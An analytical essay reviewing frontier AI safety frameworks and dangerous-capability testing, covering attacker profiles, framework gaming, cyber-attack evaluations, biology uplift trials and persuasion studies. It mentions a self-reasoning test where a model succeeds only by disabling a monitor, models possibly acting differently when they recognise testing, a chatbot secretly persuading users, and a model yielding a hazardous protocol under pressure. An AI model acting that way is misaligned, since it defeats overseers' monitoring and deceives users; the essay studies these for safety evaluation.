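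Signing the Code is one way for a company to show that it complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's law SB 53 requires large developers to publish theirs, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* notes that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. It is unclear what would count as a violation, and a law like this could encourage companies to make vague promises, since a promise to do what is "appropriate" is hard to break.

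Companies have begun to separate legal compliance from their main policies. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework that explains how its practices match the Californian law and the European Code, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as its foundation. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Separating the documents may keep the main policies focused, but readers now need both to know what a company has promised to test.

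### Scores for risk modeling

The SaferAI reviewers scored each company from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria. Some of these concern risk modeling, or how well a framework explains how a model's abilities could lead to harm. Meta scored highest on risk modeling, at 41%, for its published outcomes and scenarios. xAI came second with 31%, partly because it listed five concrete steps someone might take to design a biological or chemical weapon with AI. The other ten companies scored between 4% and 29%.

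No company published estimates of how likely or severe its scenarios were. All 12 companies scored 10% or less on having a process to find kinds of risk not already on their lists. Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

These scores measure written commitments, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* states that they do not measure the quality of the processes. The reviewers took their criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods. They also ignored research papers, so DeepMind got no credit for its study of 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Meta scored 21% overall and DeepMind 20%, whereas a rival assessment that looked at a wider range of evidence gave Meta 5% and DeepMind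 20%. The scores predate version 2 of Meta's framework, which made its scenarios more detailed, but also version 3 of Anthropic's, which dropped the duty to argue that its list had no serious gaps.

### Specifying the attacker

Even frameworks that mention attackers often describe them loosely. Zhang collected the descriptions in all 12 frameworks as of April 2026. The startup Magic gave one of the most specific: a malicious person with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of computing power. Others used labels such as "well-resourced" or "medium-skilled" without explaining them. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attacker for weapons or cyberattacks.

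To run a realistic test, a tester needs to know what resources the attacker has. For example, the tester has to decide whether to give a model five attempts at a task or a hundred. If the model succeeds 3% of the time and the attempts are independent, it has a 14% chance of at least one success in five attempts and a 95% chance in a hundred. The same model could therefore look safe or dangerous depending on how many attempts the tester assumes an attacker would make.

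Zhang proposes that developers describe every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organization, infrastructure, money and time. The developer would choose a level for each attribute before running the tests, much as medical researchers commit to a method of analysis before a trial. RAND has already used similar profiles to study the theft of AI models, including one of a single professional with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

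A shared scheme would also make results easier to compare. Zhang points to ratings of companies' environmental and social conduct, where six agencies each chose their own attributes to measure. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in what they measured accounted for 38% of the disagreement.

The proposal is a master's project based on existing research, and the method has not been tried as part of it. Committing to an attacker profile in advance would stop a developer from weakening the attacker after seeing a bad result, but the developer could still choose a weak attacker at the start. It also would not help when the danger is the model itself. Developers that publish their models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, have the most reason to use the method because they cannot recall a published model or monitor its users. They may also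 be the least likely to use it. Zhang found that major developers of such models, including DeepSeek, had largely not published descriptions of the attackers they worry about.

### Where discretion allows gaming

A developer that writes its own framework chooses the scenarios, the attacker, the tests and the threshold, and decides whether its model has crossed it. At Meta, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign the risk level. Meta has no fixed set of evaluations, does not put a figure on "significant financial loss", and keeps the detailed steps of its scenarios secret. The secrecy has a good reason, since a detailed attack plan could help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether Meta chose the right bottleneck.

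xAI's framework is the most suspicious case. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, xAI's draft contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber evaluations. In August, it published the final framework without those thresholds. This does not prove that xAI removed them because of Grok 4, but it is consistent with xAI wanting to avoid a finding that the model had exceeded them.

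Developers can also use threat scenarios to narrow a requirement. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its security standard had to stop. It argued that the weapons scenarios involved large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which was more likely to result from a jailbreak than from theft by an employee. The argument is reasonable, and Anthropic published it in its list of changes, where critics can dispute it. But the exclusion also relieved the company of a difficult security problem, and a less careful developer could use similar reasoning to remove almost any requirement.

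Developers can also use comparisons with competitors to justify relaxing their standards. In their 2025 frameworks, OpenAI and Anthropic allowed themselves to consider whether rivals had already created a similar risk. If every company does this, standards can fall across the industry. Anthropic still permits these comparisons, but its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must now approve the Risk Report if such a comparison plays a major role in a decision to proceed.

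A capability-based framework gives the developer fewer choices, since there is no hypothetical attacker whom the developer could assume to be weak, but the developer can still game the tests by not trying hard to bring out the model's abilities. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the nonprofit evaluator METR, found that only seven of the 12 policies dealt with this problem. Frameworks can also be vague about safeguards. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, praises the 2025 version's more sensible structure but objects that OpenAI did not say how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

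Independent reviewers could limit all of these forms of gaming. Anthropic requires a full outside review of a Risk Report only when the report covers a model above the automated research threshold and its public version omits important information. The company decides whether the model is above the threshold. Since April 2026 the trust can also request a review, which makes it harder for management to avoid one.

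### Have the lists grown or shrunk?

The four companies have changed their categories and thresholds in different directions.

| Company | Categories added | Categories dropped | Other changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, 2025 to 2026 | Loss of control; nuclear and radiological risks and physical autonomy as topics for research | None | Lower bar for a model's contribution, milder default response |
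| Anthropic, 2025 to 2026 | Sabotage by misaligned AI | Radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber operations, previously only under assessment | Implied promise to pause dropped, one of two AI research thresholds removed |
| OpenAI, 2023 to 2025 | Research categories | Persuasion | Five conditions that every tracked danger must meet |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 to 2026 | Harmful manipulation; reasoning that could help a model evade control | Autonomy as a separate category | Earlier warning level, higher security standard for misuse |

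The companies disagree about which dangers their frameworks should cover. OpenAI dropped persuasion because it did not fit the criteria for severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found this decision unconvincing. DeepMind's first framework listed only autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research (Google DeepMind, 2024), but the company later added harmful manipulation. Companies that sign the European Code must consider manipulation whatever their own frameworks say.

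Anthropic's removal of cyber operations from its list of dangers is harder to explain. Williams and Freund found no reason for it in the new policy, and suggested that the company might no longer expect cyber operations to cause a catastrophe. Yet Anthropic then restricted access to its model Mythos because of cybersecurity concerns, so it was evidently still watching for the danger. That is reassuring about its conduct, but nobody could have predicted the restriction from the policy.

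AI safety frameworks show little sign of the requirement inflation that troubled the Pentagon. In 2024, Anthropic changed its required full assessments from every three months to every six because frequent testing was crowding out more thorough testing and better methods. Reporting duties have grown instead. Meta now promises preparedness reports, assessments of internal use and a description of how its models should behave, and Anthropic has added Risk Reports and a public list of safety goals. This fits the guess that developers, unlike armed services, prefer fewer binding requirements, since a report costs a company much less than a delayed release.

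## What tests of capability classes show

Many tests of a model's dangerous capabilities need no human volunteers. Testers can ask the model questions about chemistry or hacking, give it software tools and a set of separate tasks, or see whether it can carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Question sets are the easiest to run on many models, but they least resemble a real attack.

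### Google DeepMind's first program

By 2024 Google DeepMind was regularly testing its Gemini models for four classes of dangerous capability. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) describes the tests. For cybersecurity, the model tried to solve hacking puzzles that people had written mainly for entertainment and practice. For persuasion, it chatted with volunteers and tried to win their trust, keep up a lie or talk them into something against their interests.

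The self-proliferation tests checked whether a model could keep itself running without human help. One task was to build a product that people would pay for. The program also tested AI research skills, such as carrying out a simple training run. The self-reasoning tests checked whether the model could work out that it was an AI with restrictions around it. In one, it had to write an angry email containing a swear word while a monitor blocked all swear words, so it could succeed only by noticing the monitor and disabling it.

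Phuong called the link between these tests and the company's threat models very rough. None of the tests was hard enough for a pass to justify drastic action, so a high score could only serve as an early warning.

Gemini 1.5 Pro followed Gemini 1.0 Ultra by only two or three months, but it scored about 20% higher on most of the tests and about 10% higher on some measures of persuasion. The testers then spent a few weeks trying to get better results from the models and gained roughly another 30%. This was more than the gain from the new model, so testing without that effort would have considerably underestimated the models.

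The team also wanted to learn more from a failed test than the fact that the model had failed. One idea was to let a person help by choosing the best of several options that the model proposed, and to measure the help in bits:

help from one choice = log₂(number of options)

Choosing one of eight options for a model gives it three bits of help, so a model that needs this at four points in a task needs 12 bits. A successor that needs only six bits is closer to succeeding alone, even though both models would score zero on the ordinary test. DeepMind hoped to plot the number of bits over time and predict when a model would pass. It had also asked superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, when models would reach some of its critical levels. They expected this as early as 2025 to 2027.

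### What a model knows and what it will tell

*FUSE*, a testing framework from September 2026, scores three stages of misuse separately: what the model knows, whether it keeps refusing when a user presses it over several rounds of conversation (which the framework calls defense), and how useful its answers would be to someone who wanted to cause harm. It also borrows a little from threat-based design by assuming an attacker with a general scientific education, no expertise in the field and no laboratory.

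They tested 12 commercial models on chemistry and biology. For knowledge, each model answered 3,773 multiple-choice questions with four options. The researchers estimated the models' ability and the questions' difficulty on the same scale, using this formula:

chance of a correct answer = 0.25 + 0.75 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

The 0.25 is the chance of guessing correctly. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 62.5% chance of answering it correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has a 91% chance.

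Knowledge was a poor predictor of the other results. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost equal in knowledge, but Opus 4 scored 90 out of 100 on defense and DeepSeek-V3 scored 60. A single refusal was also a poor predictor of later responses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro refused one hazardous request in the opening round but supplied a complete protocol by the fifth.

Only 304 of the 3,773 questions concerned specific hazards, and 265 of those were about chemistry. The rest tested ordinary science, and some came from Chinese college entrance exams. Ranking the models on the 304 hazard questions alone gave nearly the same order as ranking them on the full set. But there is reason to doubt the biology score, because only 39 of its questions concerned specific hazards.

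A bigger problem was that some models often returned empty replies. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 78.5% of the conversation turns, probably because a filter outside the model had removed the text. *FUSE* counts an empty reply as a refusal, which is reasonable for judging the product that customers use but reveals little about what the model could do without the filter.

The choice also changes the ranking. In a separate set of 200 questions, Opus 4.5 withheld 23% of its answers, and the rest averaged 75.67 out of 100 for harmfulness. Multiplying the share it answered by that average gives an expected harm of about 58, the lowest of the 12 models. But it openly refused only 3.5% of the questions. If the filter were removed and the answers it had blocked were as harmful as the others, the figure would be 73, and GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 would look safer than Opus 4.5.

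An older model, GPT-4o-mini, graded the answers and conversations. Three human experts also graded 50 of the conversations, and GPT-4o-mini's defense scores were on average 24 points higher than theirs. The gap was 40 points for the conversations that GPT-4o-mini had labeled unsafe. It ranked the conversations in roughly the same order as the experts, so its scores can help rank models. They are much less useful for deciding whether a model has crossed a fixed threshold.

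*FUSE* leaves out models that work alone for long periods, groups of models that work together, and anything that happens in the physical world. A developer that relied on this framework alone could therefore miss a model that knows little more than its rivals but is much better at carrying out a long plan. The *FUSE* trial in cybersecurity covered only three old models and 16 attack scenarios.

### From separate tasks to a whole network

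Task suites come closer to testing whether a model can act on its knowledge. Irregular compared GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on challenges involving real software and hardware.

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra clearly did better than Sol, but the difficulty labels did not predict the results very well. Sol did slightly better on hard challenges than on easy ones, and Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. This might be chance if each group was small. Models may also find different challenges hard than people do, in which case a tester who stopped after the medium challenges would have underestimated Astra.

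The same model's results also vary widely between suites. Astra solved 20 of Irregular's 22 small tasks at least once, succeeded 59% of the time in a suite that requires planning a full attack and recovering from mistakes, and solved none of the elite challenges. A company could truthfully describe Astra as nearly perfect or as unable to do the hardest work, depending on which result it published.

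AISI uses its simulated networks to test whole attacks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps of The Last Ones. AISI reported that the model finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

AISI then built Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's authority on cyber defense, reviewed the design. Earlier networks had contained a weak path for the model to find, but this one did not. It also followed many of the practices that security experts recommend to real companies. Constantin reported these results:

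| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run stopped because of an unrelated infrastructure problem, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both successful models formed hypotheses about the network, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

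Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence that the model can do this reliably. If its true success rate were below about 78%, it would have less than a 5% chance of succeeding in all 12 runs, assuming the runs were independent.

The conditions favored the model, though. AISI had turned off the model's cyber safeguards, so the results do not describe what an ordinary customer could do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. This makes the result weaker evidence about the early part of an attack, when an intruder has to get that access alone. If Sol had the same extra access, the error cannot explain why Sol failed and the newer models succeeded.

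### A realistic target without an attacker

Zero Energy has features of both designs. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as "threat-modelled", meaning that its builders planned its defenses around how intruders might attack. But, as with The Last Ones, they specified no attacker.

Letting the models choose the route improved coverage. AISI learned that they could find routes its own experts had not intended to leave. Planting a weakness would have shown only whether the models could find that weakness, and a threat-based test that followed the steps of past break-ins could easily have missed the unintended routes.

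However, the same result means different things for different attackers. An intelligence agency may already be able to break into such a network, so the model would mainly let it attack many more targets for the same money. At $168, cost would no longer be the main obstacle for a small criminal gang, but the gang would still need to get into the network and obtain a model without safeguards. The test is more directly relevant to the threat of a model acting on its own, because nobody helped the model in the test either. An evaluator has to add at least one of these scenarios to get from 12 successes to an estimate of risk.

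The largest uncertainty is probably whether defenders would have caught the models. AISI has noted that its networks lack active defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alerts, so a model that triggers many alerts can score as well as one that triggers none. In the median run of GPT-6.2 Astra, a security team would have had more than 15 hours to notice the intrusion. Rodriguez and colleagues had already found that cyber tests paid too little attention to evading detection, and Zero Energy does not fill that gap.

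AISI said that the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet OpenAI's Critical threshold. This is reasonable, since new kinds of attack on hardened targets are enough to meet it. But Zero Energy is a single simulated network, so its results do not prove that the models meet the threshold. A model can also meet it by finding unknown flaws in many real systems, and Zero Energy is weaker evidence of that ability.

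### Why a pass proves more than a failure

If a model breaks into a network once, testers know it can do so under those conditions. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have given it too few attempts, too little computing power or poor tools. To show that a model cannot do something, testers would have to rule out every method that a determined user might try.

Testers can miss an ability if they run too few attempts. In AISI's April results, Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 30%, it would have had a 34% chance of failing every attempt had AISI run only three. AISI might then have reported that no model could finish the attack.

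Even a longer run of failures leaves a lot of doubt about whether a model can succeed. A model that succeeds 22% of the time still has about a 5% chance of failing 12 times in a row, and an attacker may be able to keep trying. Sol's failures on Zero Energy are therefore good evidence that it was less capable than its successors, but weaker evidence that it could never have succeeded.

Computing power matters in a similar way. In The Last Ones, AISI let some models use up to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. It allowed only 2.5 million tokens when it estimated the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete. An attacker willing to pay for 40 times as much computing power might get much further than those estimates suggest.

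Models may also recognize that they are being tested and behave differently. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation that this awareness may be more common than the company believes.

A pass can mislead too, though less often. A model may have seen the answer in its training data, or a mistake in the setup may have made the task easier, as happened to some extent with Zero Energy. Testers can usually check for either problem by reading the record of what the model did. They have a much harder time working out from the record of a failure what the model would have done with better tools.

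Negative results are still useful, and they are more convincing if the testers tried hard to help the model succeed, gave it many attempts, and found that it was also far from completing easier versions of the task. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps out of 32 would have been a warning even if it had never completed all 32. But a negative result applies only to the model and tools tested, and it can quickly become outdated. For example, Sol never solved Zero Energy, but the next model solved it in every completed run.

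### Saturation and training toward a test

A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. In the cybersecurity trial in *FUSE*, three old models scored between 98.7% and 100% on the multiple-choice questions. Such scores reveal little because, under the formula for those questions, a model whose ability is four units above a question's difficulty already has a 98.7% chance of answering correctly, and two more units raise that chance only to 99.8%. The same increase in ability raises the chance far more on a question that is hard for the model.

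Harder tests are becoming saturated too. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of hacking skill, up from 78.5% for Sol (Goryachev, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra Scored 100% on an AI Cybersecurity Benchmark*). The next model could be much better than Astra and get the same score. Zero Energy has a similar problem after a single use, because both Astra models succeeded in every completed run. The test can still be used to compare their speed and cost.

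Testers can delay saturation by using a scale without a maximum. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of cyber task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the horizon's doubling time fell from eight months in November 2025 to 4.7 months in February 2026. The implied yearly growth rose from almost threefold to almost sixfold. Newer models then exceeded the faster projection as well. With this scale, testers still have to keep writing longer tasks and finding out how long experts need for them.

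Scores can also rise because questions from a public test ended up in the training data, or because the developer trained the model on very similar tasks. The score then overstates how well the model would do on an unfamiliar problem. This probably does not explain most of Astra's progress, because Astra also beat Zero Energy, which was new. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports AISI's view that hacking ability increasingly comes from general improvements in programming and autonomy, without specific training for it.

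If that view is right, developers cannot avoid dangerous abilities just by not training for them, and evaluators should test for hacking whenever a model gets much better at programming, even if its developer intended it for something else.

Training can also move a danger score in the other direction. *FUSE* warns that a developer can improve its score by adding refusals or a stricter filter without reducing what the model can do. This kind of gaming is more worrying for safety, because anyone who steals the model or gets past the filter still gets all of its abilities. Developers also have mixed incentives, since a high hacking score helps them sell the model to defenders, while a low danger score helps them release it sooner. Evaluators can partly guard against gaming by keeping their tests secret and by testing with the safeguards off, as AISI did.

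### From scores to a verdict

In November 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Mythos 5.2 had crossed its higher threshold for chemical and biological weapons, which concerns replacing rare experts in developing new weapons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the evidence Anthropic published, including an exercise in which teams worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare earths.

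Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days. Their estimate for work done with the earlier Claude Opus 5.5 was 8.4 days. Twenty-seven of the 32 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. If a working day is eight hours, the graders' estimate implies that the model made the teams at least seven times as fast.

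Other results were weaker. No report has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found that the model often cited research that was only superficially relevant and overstated the originality of small variations on existing work. Teams also had trouble with the software around the model, so some of the weak results may not reflect its abilities.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. The argument depends on a threat scenario in which the bottleneck in developing a new weapon is the judgment of a leading specialist. A model that saves weeks of reading but has poor judgment does not remove that bottleneck. The same scores would support the opposite conclusion if the bottleneck were the amount of routine work. Evaluators who measure broad abilities therefore still need assumptions about the attacker to decide what level of ability is dangerous.

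Mowshowitz agreed with the verdict but asked what score would have changed it, and complained that such decisions come down to "vibes". But he disagreed with Anthropic's finding on automated research. METR had estimated that AI was speeding up the company's research and development by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly three.

His more serious doubt is whether this method would catch a sudden change in advance. Each new model does somewhat better than the last, and each improvement seems too small to matter, but five increases of 15% double a score. Someone may also find a way around the weaknesses that have kept a model below the threshold. Anthropic could reduce the first problem by announcing, before the next test, what feasibility score would make it reconsider. Any number would be partly arbitrary, and the company might have to revise it, but outsiders could at least see when it did.

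Much also depends on what a company does while it is unsure. In September, Anthropic judged in its *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 that the model fell short of the same threshold, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards already on the public version. OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so it tested its safeguards more heavily to make sure they were strong enough for a model at that level. The two cases involve different dangers, and Anthropic may have had better grounds for its judgment. But tests can rarely prove that an ability is absent, so OpenAI's response is the safer default when the evidence is close to the threshold.

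## What trials with people show

Researchers can run an uplift trial to measure directly how much a model would help a particular person, which tests of the model alone do not measure. They recruit people who resemble an attacker, randomly assign them to work with or without the model, give everyone the same task, and compare the results. Because the assignment is random, the two groups should on average be alike except for access to the model.

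### From a scenario to a trial

Researchers choose the participants, comparison group, task and outcome based on a threat scenario. Suppose they worry that someone without laboratory training, working alone, could use AI to build a known virus from its genetic sequence. They would recruit people with almost no laboratory experience and stop them from asking experts for help. The comparison group would have the resources such a person could use without AI, mainly the internet. The task would be the step that probably stops most novices, and the outcome would be whether participants complete it.

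If the scenario were a state weapons program, the participants would instead be trained virologists working in teams, and the comparison group would have specialist software and colleagues to consult. Both groups might be able to complete the task, so the researchers would probably measure how much time the model saved.

The comparison group is easy to get wrong. Search engines now answer many questions with AI, so people with ordinary internet access are partly using AI too. If researchers deliberately let the comparison group use older models, as Meta's definition of uplift permits, they measure only what the new model adds to the older ones.

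### Writing a protocol and working in a laboratory

Two biology studies compared non-experts who had AI with non-experts who had only the internet, and the results seem to conflict. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* described the first in December 2025. Participants wrote protocols, or step-by-step instructions, for viral recovery, which means producing live virus from its genetic material. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol.

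Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so multiplying the odds by 4.7 multiplies the number of successes by less than 4.7. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.25. Multiplying by 4.7 gives about 1.18, which is a success rate of 54%, or 2.7 times as many successes. If 50% of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's rate would be 82%, or about 1.6 times as many successes, which would also be a large improvement.

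*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in a real laboratory with 153 volunteers from around Boston, mostly undergraduates. All had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models, and the researchers then randomly chose who could use them in the trial. The volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to complete five tasks. Their only other instruction was safety training, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The group without language models could use the internet, but the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search results. Nobody in either group could email or message an outsider.

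Three of the tasks counted toward the main result: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use to carry genes into cells.

| | AISI's protocol study | Hong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| People | Non-experts | 153 novices, mostly undergraduates |
| Comparison group | Internet alone | Internet with AI tools blocked |
| Task | Write a protocol for viral recovery | Complete three laboratory tasks in eight weeks |
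| Result | 4.7 times the odds of a feasible protocol | 4 of 77 succeeded with AI, 5 of 76 without |
| Uncertainty | 2.8 to 7.9 times the odds | 0.24 to 2.62 times the success rate |

The laboratory result does not prove that the models were useless, because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

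The AI group did slightly better on the study's other measures. In that group, 69% of people grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. They also did so about six days sooner. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.6. They had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main comparison.

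If AI had helped as much in the laboratory as it did with protocols, the trial would probably have detected it. Had AI multiplied the odds of finishing by 4.7, about 19 of the 77 people would have completed the three tasks, but only four did. Even the bottom of AISI's range would imply about 13, which is close to the upper end of the trial's own uncertainty range.

### Why the two results differ

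Better models are an unlikely explanation. Hong and colleagues gave people the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that block dangerous answers. They added GPT-5 when it came out during the trial. AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, so its participants can't have used anything much newer.

The tasks differed far more. AISI's participants needed to produce a good document, which is what a language model does best. The people in the laboratory had to keep their cells free of contamination and judge by eye whether the cells were healthy. Both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, probably because a video can show how to do these things.

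In the DNA task, the models also often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the internet group, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. AISI found a similar weakness in models tested alone, which could retrieve DNA sequences from databases but struggled to join them in the right order. Novices often can't spot such mistakes, though an expert might.

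Some people may also have used the models badly. Forty percent of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failing experiment might have helped the model diagnose it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) provides some support for this explanation. Novices with a model were about four times as accurate on biology tests as novices without one, but they did worse than the models alone.

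Evidence is mixed on whether using a model more helps people succeed. In its laboratory studies, AISI found that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed, while Hong and colleagues found no clear link. Neither finding is as reliable as a randomized comparison, because people chose how much to use the model, and someone whose experiment is failing may ask more questions.

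The difference between the tasks seems the best explanation. A good protocol removes one obstacle for novices, but most still fail at the lab work. The trial also showed that experts can misjudge which steps are hardest for novices. They had expected growing cells to be hard, because people usually learn it from a mentor, yet more than half of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expected. An evaluation of cell growth alone would have tested a step that many novices can already do.

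### Newer models and trained biologists

Hong and colleagues warned against treating their result as a worst case, because models and people's skill in using them were both improving. In a 2026 Anthropic trial, trained biologists wrote plans for a catastrophic biological scenario. Those with AI earned 64% of the available points, compared with 37% for those with only the internet. Even the best plans were not fully workable.

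This trial used both newer models and better-trained people, so it can't show how much each contributed to the gain. Like AISI's study, it measured plans. A trained biologist may be able to carry out a good plan, so better planning could matter more for this group than for undergraduates. Only a laboratory trial could confirm that. Anthropic's later exercise with Mythos 5.2 is weaker evidence because it used graders' estimates instead of a comparison group.

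### One open conversation or eight weeks of hints

Researchers can run persuasion trials with thousands of people who take part from home. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting it. Many trials guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to have the conversation.

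In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, the first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second group used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had one conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

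The secret arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were of similar size, chance could easily produce a difference of 0.034, although adjusting for people's original views would reduce the noise.

These results come from one experiment, unlike those of the two biology studies, so differences in the people or the period cannot explain the gap. Much of it probably arises because most people rarely discuss a particular economic policy with a chatbot. Secrecy may also have weakened the arguments, since a chatbot that has to stay unnoticed cannot argue forcefully.

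Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into an openly persuasive conversation. For example, if only one person in 20 agreed to such a conversation, a 21-point effect on those who did would average about 1 point across everyone.

The conclusion is strongest for a chatbot that people use for their own purposes, and weaker for a campaign that contacts voters itself or a fraudster who needs only a few victims. A shift of a single point could also decide a very close vote if a company biased a chatbot that most of the country used. Evaluators who want to know whether AI threatens elections therefore have to decide who would be persuading people and how they would reach them.

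### Competing with expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues studied the second step, acceptance, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). In three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with an AI or a human persuader, and rated the policy again. They were not told which kind of persuader they had. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. These debaters helped choose the policies, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win up to £1,000. The table gives the effects in points, measured against a neutral chat.

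| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The comparison group matters here too. A campaign with nobody to talk to voters would gain about 13 points per conversation by using AI, while one that already employed canvassers would gain about six by replacing them. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 21 points from the other experiment, which used a yes-or-no question.

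Most of the AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It replied in under a second with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers slowed the AI down and shortened its messages to match the debaters', its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted the conversation's effect well, whether or not the claims were true. These results suggest that AI might have less of an advantage in spoken conversation, where it can't deliver 300 words at once, but the experiments covered only text.

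In a fourth experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The donations are useful evidence because changing someone's opinion does not always change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, found that effects on attitudes and on actions can be uncorrelated, and that conversations packed with information were less effective at getting people to act. Evaluators who measured only attitudes could therefore pick the wrong model or strategy as the most dangerous.

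Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had disappeared. This may not matter to someone who wants to win a vote next week, but lasting influence would probably require many conversations.

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares trials with events in the style of an economist and argues that AI's persuasive power in studies has not translated into persuasion in the real world.

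Tadepalli argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies already have this technology, so its effects should be visible by now. This is a fair objection to the trials, but a shift of a few points would be hard to notice without a comparison group.

### Slow, expensive and soon out of date

The laboratory trial used over 22,000 hours of participants' time but was still too small to reliably detect a doubling of a 6.6% success rate. By the usual formula, an 80% chance of detecting that effect would require about 250 people in each group, more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. A run on Zero Energy needs no volunteers and costs a few hundred dollars.

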